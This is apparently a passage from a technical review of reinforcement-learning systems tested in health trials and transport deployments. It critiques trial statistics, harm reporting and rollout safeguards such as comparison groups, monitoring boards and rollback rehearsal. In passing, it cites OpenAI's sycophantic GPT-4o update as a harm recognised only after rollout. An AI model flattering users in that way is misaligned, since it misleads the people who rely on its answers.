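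Trella and colleagues used the same test on Oralytics, for 16 combinations of time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use. They found real learning in some of them, including two of the three they highlighted. The algorithm learned that a prompt helps in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning when someone has been brushing almost ideally, has received prompts about 45% of the time and opened the app the day before. The algorithm seemed to have learned that a prompt helps in the morning when someone has been brushing poorly, has received the same share of prompts and did not open the app, but the simulations produced similar patterns by chance.

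With 16 combinations tested at the 5% level, one false positive would not be surprising. The second finding may also result partly from the reward's penalties for frequent prompts, which the linear model extends to people just below the thresholds. In that case, what the algorithm learned partly reflects its designers' assumption that prompts annoy people who brush well.

Even when a system really learns, its users may gain little. When Trella and colleagues used the trial data to simulate Oralytics, average brushing quality was 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person and 69.7 seconds with the shared model. A team should therefore ask how much users gain from an adaptive feature as well as whether it learned anything.

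### A decision procedure

The blood-pressure reminder app from earlier sections can show how these methods fit together. Its baseline is the fixed-time reminder it also uses as its fallback.

The team first randomly assigns some users to a comparison group that stays on the baseline for as long as the learned policy runs. Off-policy estimates cannot replace this group, because the effect of months of learned reminders can only be measured against people who have never had them. The group also helps the team detect changes that affect everyone, such as a drug shortage. It has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. With 300 people on the baseline, 2,700 on the learned policy and about 60% of patients reaching their blood-pressure target, even a single planned comparison has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 1,000 on the baseline and 2,000 on the learned policy, the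 margin is under 4. Because patients in the comparison group give up any benefit of the new policy, the baseline must be care that a competent pharmacist would still choose.

The alarm for a reported double dose or fall stays active throughout. Before launch, the team also writes down what it will do in response to each overall result. The interval in this table is a confidence sequence for on-time doses under the learned policy minus those under the baseline. The thresholds are illustrative.

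| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Whole interval below zero, overall or among people over 75 | Withdraw the policy |
| Lower end above −1 percentage point, and no unexplained serious harm | Move to the next stage |
| Whole interval above zero at the final stage | Make the policy the default, but keep the comparison group |
| No clear result by the deadline | Return to the baseline |

Withdrawing a policy should require less evidence than promoting one. If the baseline is safe, withdrawing a good policy by mistake loses some convenience, whereas keeping a bad one can injure people. The team could use an 80% interval for withdrawal and a 95% interval for promotion. Checking several groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm, so the team has to allow for these checks when it sets those levels.

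The policy then goes to 30 users, 300 and finally 3,000. If it seriously harmed 1 user in 50, there would be about a 55% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first stage. The second stage would almost certainly reveal the problem, with about six users seriously harmed. Going straight to 3,000 users could seriously harm about 60. Each stage must last longer than the harm takes to appear. OpenAI, for example, had finished rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update before it recognised the problem. If the app keeps learning between stages, the later stages test the update procedure and its limits, not the policy that passed the first stage.

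An independent monitoring board should see the results by group and have the power to stop the release. For this app, its members could be a doctor, a statistician and a patient, none of whom gains from the app's growth. The UK ECMO trial stopped early on such a committee's advice, once the benefit was clear. The company must put the board's authority in writing, because managers who have already announced a launch may otherwise treat a warning as one opinion among many.

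Finally, the team rehearses the return to the previous policy before any user gets the new one, and again after major software changes. If the switch takes a day, as it did for GPT-4o, a service that makes 10,000 decisions a day could make 10,000 more under a policy already known to be faulty. The rehearsal should measure how long the switch takes and check that phones discard stored reminders and that the old policy still runs with the current data format.

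The team should restore the last version that passed every check, which may not be last week's. If a fault has been growing for two months, last week's policy probably has it too. The team also has to stop the next scheduled update, or the software may learn the same fault again from the same data. Patients who muted the app because of bad reminders will not hear the good ones after the rollback, so pharmacy staff need to call them.

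## What trials in healthcare have found

Most completed trials of learning systems in healthcare have tested messages, such as prompts to walk more or take a tablet. The measured benefits are small or uncertain, and few of the trials report on harm. For drug dosing, where a bad choice could seriously injure a patient, researchers have trained the policy before the trial and tested it on very few patients.

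A trial cannot show that learning helped if it only compares people who get messages chosen by a learning system with people who get none, because messages chosen without learning might have worked as well. The trial also needs a group that gets messages from the same set, chosen at random or by a simple rule. Two of the trials below had such a group.

### Do learned messages beat random ones?

The largest trial is PEARL, which Google ran with Fitbit users in the United States. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report that 13,463 adults who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day joined between February and June 2024. Each took part for 60 days in one of four randomly assigned groups:

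- The control group got no study messages, though Fitbit's ordinary reminders continued.
- The random group got one message a day, on one of six themes (planning, for example), in the morning or the afternoon. Software drew the theme and the time by lot.
- The fixed group got the same kinds of message, weighted towards the barriers to exercise that each person had reported in a survey at the start.
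- The learning group got messages from a contextual bandit, which chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time. Its reward was the change in the person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their own baseline.

The bandit retrained every week on data from the whole learning group, and the team checked each new model on held-out data before release. This table shows how many more daily steps the learning group gained than each of the other groups, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

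| Learning group compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 | 95% interval for month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 | 46 to 374 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 | −15 to 309 |
| Fixed messages | 238 | 135 | −25 to 295 |

The main outcome was the step count in the second month, when the learning group was 210 steps ahead of the control group, or about 4% of the starting average of 5,600. Its lead over the groups that received random or fixed messages could have been due to chance. The control group gained about 290 steps, perhaps because volunteers were motivated or because the weather improved.

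The article's abstract lists the 210-step result among the prespecified primary analyses, but the methods section lists four other comparisons as primary: random against control, learning against random, fixed against random, and learning against fixed. None of the four was significant. An ethics board had approved a protocol in advance, but the team registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov retrospectively, so readers cannot use the registry to confirm which comparisons the team chose before seeing the data. The trial does not rule out a useful benefit from learning, because its standard errors were so large that a true advantage of 200 steps over random messages would have reached significance only about two-thirds of the time.

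The main analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the article incorrectly gives 68%). Of those left out, 1,522 withdrew, 1,511 recorded too few days of steps, and most of the rest had presumably failed the eligibility checks. The analysis kept 55% of the control group and 59% of the learning group, and a statistical test showed that the data were not missing purely by chance. The remaining groups may therefore differ in ways that randomisation would have prevented.

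The bandit learned from its whole group at once, so ordinary standard errors are too small, as in Oralytics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their day-by-day model, but it also seems to apply to the comparisons in the table.

The article also leaves it unclear how often the system experimented. The system used epsilon-greedy, and the article defines epsilon as the probability of a random choice, but it then contradicts this definition by stating that a lower epsilon means more exploration. Epsilon was 0.7 or 0.8, so the system followed its own recommendation on either 20–30% or 70–80% of days. The higher range seems more likely for a system meant to personalise, but the learning group's mix of messages differed only modestly from the random group's. Anyone trying to reproduce the trial, or to judge how many users got deliberately random messages, would need to know which range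 is right.

PEARL reports no adverse-event results. Extra walking can cause falls and strains, and the trial would have been a good opportunity to record any injuries. Users complained that some messages were written as if they had pavements or stairs nearby when they did not, which points to a possible hazard. The fixed group received many of these messages. A developer could ask about local conditions before sending such a suggestion.

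The learning group's lead shrank between the first and second months. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the reward covered only the next 24 hours and did not penalise messages that made people lose interest later. The exit survey is a weaker guide to what users gained, because 11% of the control group rated the customisation of the messages favourably despite having received none. The figure was 37% in the learning group and 27% in the random group.

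### Mental-health texts in StayWell

StayWell's software, by contrast, kept a separate model for each person and updated it every morning (*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025). It chose which of six kinds of advice to send, if any, and at which of three times of day. The reward was the person's answer to a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. A second group got the same advice texts at random, and a control group got only the mood question and its follow-ups.

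The trial ran from December 2021 to July 2022, lasted 60 days for each person and included 1,121 people in its final sample. Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell by 3.1 points with learned texts, 2.5 with random texts and 2.7 with the mood question alone. Anxiety scores fell by 2.9, 2.1 and 2.2 points. The differences between groups were not statistically significant for either measure, so the trial did not support its main hypothesis that learned texts would help most. People in the control group answered more of the mood questions (81%) than those in the learning group (74%).

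All three groups improved, but the trial had no untreated group to show how much of the change would have happened without any texts. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that tracking one's mood may itself be a treatment. The improvement could also have occurred because people often join such trials when they feel particularly bad and then improve anyway.

The algorithm had very little data to learn from. Six kinds of advice at three times of day, plus the choice of sending none, make 19 options. At a 74% response rate, one person supplies about 44 mood ratings in 60 days, or two or three per option, even before accounting for weekdays or recent mood. A model shared across participants would have had far more data, and the researchers suggest it as a possible change, though it would bring back PEARL's problem with standard errors.

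People with mild depression did better with learned texts than with random ones. This finding came from one of four subgroup analyses that the team ran after seeing the main result, so it does little more than justify another trial.

A coding error gave 97 people in the learning group, probably about a fifth of it, the wrong messages, and the team removed them from the analysis. This weakens the comparison, because comparable people were not removed from the other two groups. The final sample had 378 people in the learning group, which implies at least 475 before the removal. The other two groups had at most 797 combined, an average of about 399 each. Random assignment in equal blocks should not produce such a large gap. The team may have recruited replacements, but the article does not explain the gap.

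The StayWell team monitored for one kind of serious harm. Software searched participants' replies for words such as "kill" and "die" in English and Spanish, and staff reviewed each alert within 24 hours. Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false, some because "skills" contains "kill" and "San Diego" contains "die". The other came from a participant who had mentioned dying. The lead researcher wrote to check on the participant, who confirmed they were safe, and the team sent crisis-line numbers.

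Such a search is useful, but it cannot find people who stop replying, and 24 hours is a long wait in an emergency. The article also reports average changes in symptoms, but not how many people in each group got worse.

### Diabetes tablets and blood glucose

The REINFORCE trial found a larger benefit, but its only comparison group received no messages. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes and followed them for six months. Everyone received electronic pill bottles. The 29 people in the learning group also got a daily text, and the system learned from the share of the previous day's doses they had taken. It selected, for example, whether a message stressed the benefits of taking tablets or the consequences of missing them.

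The algorithm was Microsoft's Personalizer, which the company later decided to retire. A developer who builds a health product on such a service needs a plan to replace it, because a different algorithm would need new evidence even if the messages stayed the same.

People in the learning group took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. The difference of 6.6 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 7.8. After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, such as education and the number of medicines, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated a benefit of 13.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Adjustment is legitimate and can correct for chance imbalances between groups in a small trial. But here it doubled the estimate and made it only just significant (P = 0.047), so the result needs to be repeated in a larger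 trial.

The benefit seemed greatest in people whose blood sugar was only moderately above target. The article reports a benefit of 36.6 percentage points for this group in its abstract and 33.6 in its results section. Both figures seem too large to take at face value, given that the subgroup had 34 people.

Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of personalisation from that of ordinary texts. They report no adverse events, which matters more here than in trials of step counts because some diabetes tablets can push blood sugar too low. A system that gets people to take more of these tablets could cause that harm while earning its full reward.

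A smaller study, *Personalized Glucose Management With AI* (Hotta, Kytö and colleagues, 2026), used the change in blood glucose itself as the reward. It tested a system that recommended a maximum amount of carbohydrate for a meal and a minimum length of walk afterwards. Six healthy researchers followed standard recommendations for six days. The software then updated its models once, and the participants followed personalised recommendations for three days.

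Average carbohydrate intake at the chosen meal fell from 60.5 to 39.1 grams, and walking time rose from 14.0 to 18.8 minutes. The reward rose from 0.65 to 0.80, which the article describes as a 23% improvement in glucose response. However, the reward is an index between 0 and 1 calculated from the rise in glucose, so a 23% higher index does not mean a 23% smaller rise. The study also had no control group, and participants had six days of practice before the personalised advice began. Eating a third less carbohydrate can be expected to reduce the rise in glucose whether or not an algorithm chose the amount.

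The printed reward formula also appears to have the wrong sign, because with the values given, a larger rise in glucose would earn a higher reward. Since participants ate less carbohydrate and walked more, this is probably a misprint rather than a software error. In a live system, the same error would train the policy to raise people's glucose. A developer can catch it in minutes by calculating the reward for one good and one bad outcome before launch.

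The pilot reports no results on harm, and the reward has no penalty for low glucose. The missing penalty is unlikely to matter for healthy researchers, but eating less and walking more can make glucose dangerously low in someone who takes insulin. The reward would need changing before a trial in the patients the system is meant for.

### Rationing therapists and COVID-19 tests

A learning system can also decide who gets a scarce service. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) tested one in a trial of 278 patients offered cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people manage chronic pain. The comparison group was offered ten telephone sessions with a therapist. For the other group, the software recommended each week whether a patient should have a full session, a shorter one or recorded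 feedback from the therapist. According to the trial's protocol, the feedback for these choices was daily step counts.

This was a *noninferiority* trial, meant to show that the new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin set in advance. It succeeded. *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that the learning programme needed substantially less of the clinicians' time. Healio (2022) reports that after six months, twice as many patients in the learning group had a clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity and pain-related disability.

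This is one of the more encouraging results, because the comparison was with a recognised treatment and the outcomes matter to patients. It does not show that the software was good at deciding who needed a therapist, because the trial had no third group with the same total therapist time shared out at random or by a simple rule. The main danger, which differs from that of a bad message, is that someone who walks more while their mood worsens might get a recording when they need a conversation. An average across the whole group could hide this.

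The Greek border system, Eva, made decisions on a much larger scale and affected people who never used it. When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only some of them for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* that Eva used results from recently screened passengers to decide whom to test next, so it learned during use.

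Before travelling, people filled in a form with details that included where they were coming from. Eva combined country, region, age and gender with recent test results to estimate which groups were most likely to carry the virus. It assigned most tests to those groups and reserved some for travellers it had little data on. If 20 travellers from a region have all tested negative, for example, the true infection rate there could still be as high as 14%, so a few more tests are worthwhile because the system could otherwise miss a growing outbreak.

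*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents the results of Eva, the system Greece used to select travellers for testing. According to the journal's press release, in Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published infection figures would have. These ratios are estimates, because Greece did not run the alternatives alongside Eva at the border. They are more credible than estimates from most medical records, because Eva itself selected whom to test, using recorded information.

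Greece's border testing still missed most infected travellers, even though it found 1.85 times as many as random testing would have. Greece tested about 17% of the 41,830 households arriving each day, according to a University of Southern California release carried by Medical Xpress (2021). Random testing on that scale would find roughly 17% of infected travellers, and 1.85 times as many is about 31%, so more than two-thirds would have entered without a positive test.

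Eva also helped officials decide when to require travellers from a country to show a negative test before arrival. Nature Asia reports an estimate that imposing this requirement early stopped 6.7% more infected travellers from entering during the peak season.

These headline results count infections found and leave out the burden on travellers. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of a Greek island, notes that officials advised people who were tested to isolate at their destination until the result arrived. Groups that Eva rated as risky, or had little data on, would have been advised to isolate more often. A full assessment would compare how many uninfected people in each group were asked to isolate, as well as the infections that the system missed.

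Eva's reward came from test results, which arrive soon after each decision and measure almost exactly what the system is meant to detect. Most health systems that learn from feedback lack a reward this prompt and accurate. For example, the mood ratings or step counts that a messaging app learns from are much weaker indicators of lasting health.

### Insulin doses

Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and too little can also be dangerous, so researchers have had systems do most of their learning away from patients.

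RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes in hospital, has come closest to routine treatment. According to *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, it learned its policy before treating patients, by trying doses on a computer model of them. The team then compared its doses with doctors' doses and finally tested it in 16 patients. Their mean daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre), and none had severe low blood sugar.

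This study is one of the few here to report the most important harm, but 16 patients are too few to show that the system is safe. Even if none of them has a severe episode, the true rate could be as high as 17%. The study had no control group, and glucose usually falls when hospital staff adjust a patient's insulin every day, so some of the improvement would probably have occurred without the software.

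The other evidence for RL-DITR is a comparison with doctors, in which its doses were off by an average of only 1.18 units. The average error can be small even when some doses are dangerous. If 99 doses out of 100 are wrong by 1 unit and the last is wrong by 20, the average error is 1.19 units. A safety assessment should report the largest errors and how often they occur, especially when the dose is too high.

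GLUCOSE, a system for patients recovering from heart surgery, also learned only from past records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes training it on 5,228 patients and testing it on two other groups. In the first test group, the system's average dosing error was 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for clinicians. In the second, which came from outside the original data, the system's error more than doubled to 1.90, compared with 2.24 for clinicians. Specialists who reviewed its doses rated them about as safe and effective as those of senior clinicians, or better. No patient's treatment depended on the system, so these results have the same limits as the AI Clinician's offline estimates.

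People with type 1 diabetes already use pumps that adjust insulin automatically, but reinforcement learning is not yet an established part of them. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes reinforcement learning methods as emerging research tools. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) set out to develop a dosing policy from continuous glucose monitor readings.

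### What message trials can say about treatment

| Study | Possible injury | Kind of learning | Benefit | Harm reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Falls and strains | During use, weekly, one shared model | 210 more steps a day than no messages; no clear gain over random ones | No adverse events reported |
| StayWell | A missed crisis, worse depression | During use, daily, one model per person | None shown over random texts or a mood question | Keyword alerts: 20, of which one was genuine |
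| REINFORCE | Low blood sugar, other drug side effects | During use, from daily doses | 13.6 points more doses taken than with no messages, after adjustment | No adverse events reported |
| Chronic pain | Too little care for someone who needs a therapist | During use, weekly recommendations | As good as standard therapy, with less therapist time | Headline results cover pain, disability and therapist time |
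| Glucose pilot | Low blood sugar, if used by people on insulin | One update after six days | Higher reward, with no control group | No results on harm |
| Eva | Missed infections, needless isolation | During use, from recent tests | An estimated 1.85 times as many infections found as by random testing | Headline results count infections, not burdens on travellers |
| RL-DITR | Severe low or high blood sugar | Beforehand, on a patient model | Lower glucose in 16 patients, with no control group | No severe low blood sugar |
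| GLUCOSE | Severe low or high blood sugar | Beforehand, from records | Better estimated results than clinicians | Specialists rated its doses; no patients treated |

Message trials provide evidence about whether a team can run a learning system. PEARL managed to retrain a model every week for thousands of people. StayWell's coding error and the technical failures in Oralytics and MiWaves are just as informative, because a system that chose doses would use the same kinds of software. An error that sends a fifth of a group the wrong text is a nuisance, but the same error with insulin doses could kill people before anyone analysed the data.

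These trials provide much less evidence about harm from treatment. Even if no one among the 3,403 people in PEARL's learning group had been harmed, that would be evidence only about walking messages. A drug acts on the body differently, and its effects can last into the next decision. A plain bandit algorithm doesn't account for these lasting effects.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a salt-reduction app that sends notifications when people arrive at a restaurant or grocery store. No sensor can record whether someone then chooses less salt, so the reward is based on whether they open the app within 30 minutes. The team expects this measure to become less useful towards the end, because people who have learned to avoid salt may no longer need the app. The worst result is probably that the app fails to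 send a few reminders, but a treatment system that learned from an equally loose measure could withhold a drug from patients who needed it.

Learning could still work for treatments despite the weak results for messages. People's insulin needs vary widely, and a monitor shows the response within hours, so adapting doses may help more than adapting the wording of a text. Treatment trials need to test for that benefit by comparing learned dosing with a good standard dosing rule. A sensible first step would be to test a policy that was trained beforehand and stays fixed during the trial, have clinicians approve every dose, and count episodes of low blood sugar in both groups.

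If standard care causes severe low blood sugar in 1% of patients, such a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a policy that doubled the rate. The result would still apply only to the locked policy, not to one that kept learning from patients.

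## What deployments in transport have found

Most transport systems that keep learning from live users match drivers with passengers, and a bad match usually means a longer wait. For systems that could cause a crash, developers have trained the policy beforehand or let it learn on a private road with a driver ready to take over.

| System | What a bad action can do | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
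| Lyft's matching of drivers and riders | Leave someone waiting, or without a ride | Continuously, from live trips |
| DiDi's matching | The same | Every ten seconds, from live trips |
| Variable speed limits on a Tennessee highway | Fail to warn drivers of a queue ahead | When engineers release new software |
| Cruise control in the CIRCLES test | Brake or close a gap dangerously | Developers trained it in simulators before the test |
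| A car learning to stay in its lane | Leave the road or hit somebody | After each attempt, on a private road |

### How Lyft matches drivers and riders

Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting ride requests and the available drivers, scores each possible pair, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to show why matching in batches helps. Driver A is three minutes from the first rider and driver B is two minutes away. A second rider, who appears a minute later, is ten minutes from A and five from B. If Lyft has already sent B to the first rider, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it waits, it can send A to the first rider and B to the second, which takes eight.

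The learning happens in the scores. For each place and time, the system estimates how much a driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours. Leaving out cancellations and a discount for later earnings, the score of a pair is:

score = fare + value of being at the destination − value of being at the driver's current location

Suppose a driver's current location is valued at $50. A $20 trip to a suburb valued at $35 scores 5 (20 + 35 − 50), while a $15 trip to an airport valued at $55 scores 20 (15 + 55 − 50), so the system ranks the airport trip higher despite its lower fare.

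After each match, the system moves its estimate for the starting location a small step towards the fare plus the value of the destination. With a step of 10%, the airport trip would raise the estimate from $50 to $52. The system counts an idle driver as a four-second trip with no fare, so the estimate gradually falls wherever drivers are waiting. When drivers were scarce in Miami around one New Year's Eve, the estimates rose above the previous week's and fell back within days.

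Lyft's developers decided against a deep neural network for the estimates because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical system. They used a weighted sum of factors such as location, time and vehicle type, which they can plot on a map and check by eye. An early version still recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases because it left out some complications of the real market.

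The system's reward is what drivers earn, so it gives lower scores to requests for trips to places where drivers earn little, and those riders may wait longer. That could matter a great deal to some of them, since Azagirre and colleagues note that people relied on Lyft during the pandemic to reach essential jobs and medical appointments. A developer could set a maximum wait separately from the reward and compare waiting times by neighbourhood.

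### Testing when users affect one another

Lyft tested its new algorithm for matching riders with drivers using a *switchback* test, which turns the algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time. An ordinary A/B test would not work because giving half the riders the new algorithm would move drivers around the city for everybody, and the comparison group would no longer show what happens without it. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, the team randomly assigns one hour to the new or old algorithm, gives the next hour the opposite, and reverses every assignment in the second week, so that each hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 a.m., runs once on each algorithm.

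After a switch, most results took two to three hours to settle, because the system can move drivers only by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, and it discarded the data around each switch. A week has 168 one-hour periods but fewer than 42 of the length Lyft needed, so the longer periods slowed the experiment.

The test ran for a month in 2021. The new algorithm reduced the share of requests that Lyft couldn't match with a driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%, and it raised the share of rides with a five-star rating by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the algorithm everywhere in late 2021. The results table gives no margins of error or starting rates. If, for example, 5% of requests had previously gone unmatched, a 13% reduction would mean finding drivers for about 7 more requests in every 1,000.

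A switchback test is poor at finding slow harms because the same drivers work under both algorithms. If the new algorithm gradually encouraged people to drive longer shifts, a tired driver could easily crash during a period assigned to the old one. To detect such an effect, Lyft would have to keep some cities on the old algorithm for months. Lyft also can't replace the experiment with off-policy evaluation of its ordinary log, because the system picks the highest-scoring matches instead of choosing at random with known probabilities.

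### DiDi's smaller and less even gains

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi uses a similar method, described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Its system matches drivers and riders every two seconds and updates its estimate of each location's value every ten. These estimates are unreliable early in the day, so the system gives more weight to the fare at first and shifts towards the learned values as trips accumulate. In the settings tuned for one city, the weight on learned values rose from 57% at the start of the day to 99% at the end.

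DiDi tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, alternating with its standard method every three hours.

| City | Ride requests (millions) | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by requests | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

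The two smallest cities supplied only about 5% of the requests, so their losses hardly affect the average. If each city counted equally, the gain in driver income would be 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that sending the nearest driver already works well where drivers and riders are sparse. If the differences are real, a company that rolled out the policy in every city because of its average result would have made the service slightly worse in those two. The three-hour periods are also a weakness because, if DiDi's markets take as long to settle as Lyft's, much of each period reflects the other algorithm's recent decisions, and the test understates both gains and losses.

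In late December 2021 DiDi made the system its main method in one large city outside China. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues estimate a 5.35% improvement in a "major performance metric" by comparing the city with others before and after the launch. This is weaker evidence than the switchback test, because DiDi did not choose the city or the date at random and demand changes over the holidays. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the reliably measured gains at around 1% over an already strong matching method.

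In both companies' systems, learning supplies the values and a conventional optimiser makes the matches. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from DiDi, combines the two steps in one learned model. That may improve the matches, but it removes the separate table of values that an engineer could check.

### Traffic signals

A traffic-signal policy chooses which directions get a green light and for how long, but engineers normally keep some of the timing outside its control. Each green has to last a minimum time, because drivers who have just started moving may brake suddenly if the light changes after two seconds. The controller then runs a fixed yellow and usually a short period of red in every direction. Pedestrians need time to finish crossing, which takes about 13 seconds on a 14-metre road at 1.1 metres per second. Many signal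 cabinets also contain a separate device that checks the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting directions are green at the same time.

These limits work like the shields described earlier, and they prevent the most obvious disasters whatever the policy has learned. The policy can still create danger while staying within them. For example, a very long wait may tempt pedestrians to cross on red, or a queue may back up onto a fast road.

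Published results on traffic signals controlled by learned policies come mostly from simulators, and the benefit they report depends on the baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the learned policy cut delay at a single junction by 46.3% compared with fixed timings and by 34.4% compared with *actuated* signals, which respond to vehicle detectors. This implies that actuated signals cut delay by about 18% compared with fixed timings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a stronger baseline, actuated signals with optimised settings, and found reductions of 11% to 31% for different traffic movements. The policy did worse when traffic patterns were very different from those in training, and the study left sensor failures for future work.

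Small practical differences can also make a policy that worked in training perform badly. *Sim2Signal* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how well policies trained in simulation work under more realistic conditions, such as signals that respond late. With a 20-second delay at one junction, the average travel time was 516 seconds for a policy transferred without adjustment and 167 seconds for one using a method called Delayed-Q. At another junction, the times were 188 and 58 seconds.

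A city could learn much more from a switchback trial at real junctions, in which the learned policy and a well-tuned actuated policy control the signals on alternate days. The city would need to record red-light running and near misses with pedestrians as well as delay.

### Speed limits on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, a learned policy chooses a speed limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour for each of 67 sets of overhead signs, to slow drivers before they reach a queue. The policy took control on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

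The team trained the policy in a traffic simulator, and it doesn't learn on the road. They then tested it on live sensor data without letting it control the signs. New versions go through about a month of this testing, then a check against a list of required behaviours. By December 2024 the team had put 16 software releases through this process.

Fixed rules restrict what the signs can show. As drivers approach a queue, the limit may fall by no more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, so the software removes any option that would break this rule before the policy selects a limit. Other rules correct the selected limit if it differs too much from the actual traffic speed, exceeds the legal maximum, or would make the limit rise at one sign and fall at the next.

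Zhang and colleagues report that the policy ran without correction up to 98% of the time. That figure is for westbound traffic and excludes signs with a lower legal maximum, where corrections were common. Including those signs lowers it to 81%. On eastbound signs with the ordinary maximum, the figure is 98% over the whole day but 87% in peak hours, when the warnings matter most. The percentages also count a decision as uncorrected even when the software had already removed some options, so they do not measure how often the policy would have broken the 10-mile rule by itself.

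The team tested the warnings on cases in which traffic slowed to below 30 miles per hour between two signs. The learned policy showed the correct 30-mile-per-hour limit in 88.6% of them, compared with 74.4% for the previous rule-based system on the same data. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. When traffic slowed unexpectedly, the learned policy responded in under a minute on average, while the older system took just over two minutes.

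The team measured the 88.6% with a network of roadside cameras that the policy did not use. When they scored the policy with the coarse radar data it used for its decisions, the result was 98.0%, because the radar missed some of the slow traffic. A team that evaluates a system only with the system's own sensors can overlook whatever those sensors miss.

### The CIRCLES test of 100 cars

Stop-and-go waves form on busy roads when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. A car that leaves more room and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. The CIRCLES project tested this on I-24 from 14 to 18 November 2022, using 100 Nissan Rogues with modified cruise control, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit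 Controllers* (2024) calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) explains that the organisers trained more than 150 drivers and sent them out on two fixed routes in the morning rush hour. Some of the controllers came from mathematical models of traffic and others from machine learning. Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* how they developed the reinforcement-learning controllers in simulators before putting them in the cars. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related controller that learned from recorded trips on the same road, and claims notable fuel savings even when few cars use it.

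*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of an article by Berkeley researchers, gives energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. This is the most specific figure for the test itself, but it is second-hand. Even if it is right, five mornings are too few to separate the effect of the cars from ordinary variation in traffic with much confidence. The fleet also used several controllers, so a result for all 100 cars cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

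### Learning from a driver's interventions

The clearest case of a car learning by itself is *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), in which the feedback came from a safety driver taking over. The team put a camera and a computer in a two-seat electric car and let it practise on 250 metres of private road. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the driver intervened. The software randomly varied the steering and speed to make the car try different actions, and the team tuned this variation partly so that the driver could anticipate it. An attempt ended if the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. The computer then updated the policy while the driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane.

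A policy that only drove straight needed a takeover about every 23 metres. The best learned policy completed the 250-metre test without one, after 11 attempts and 15 minutes of training. This was impressive in 2018, but one clean run of that length is still compatible with an average of one takeover about every 83 metres.

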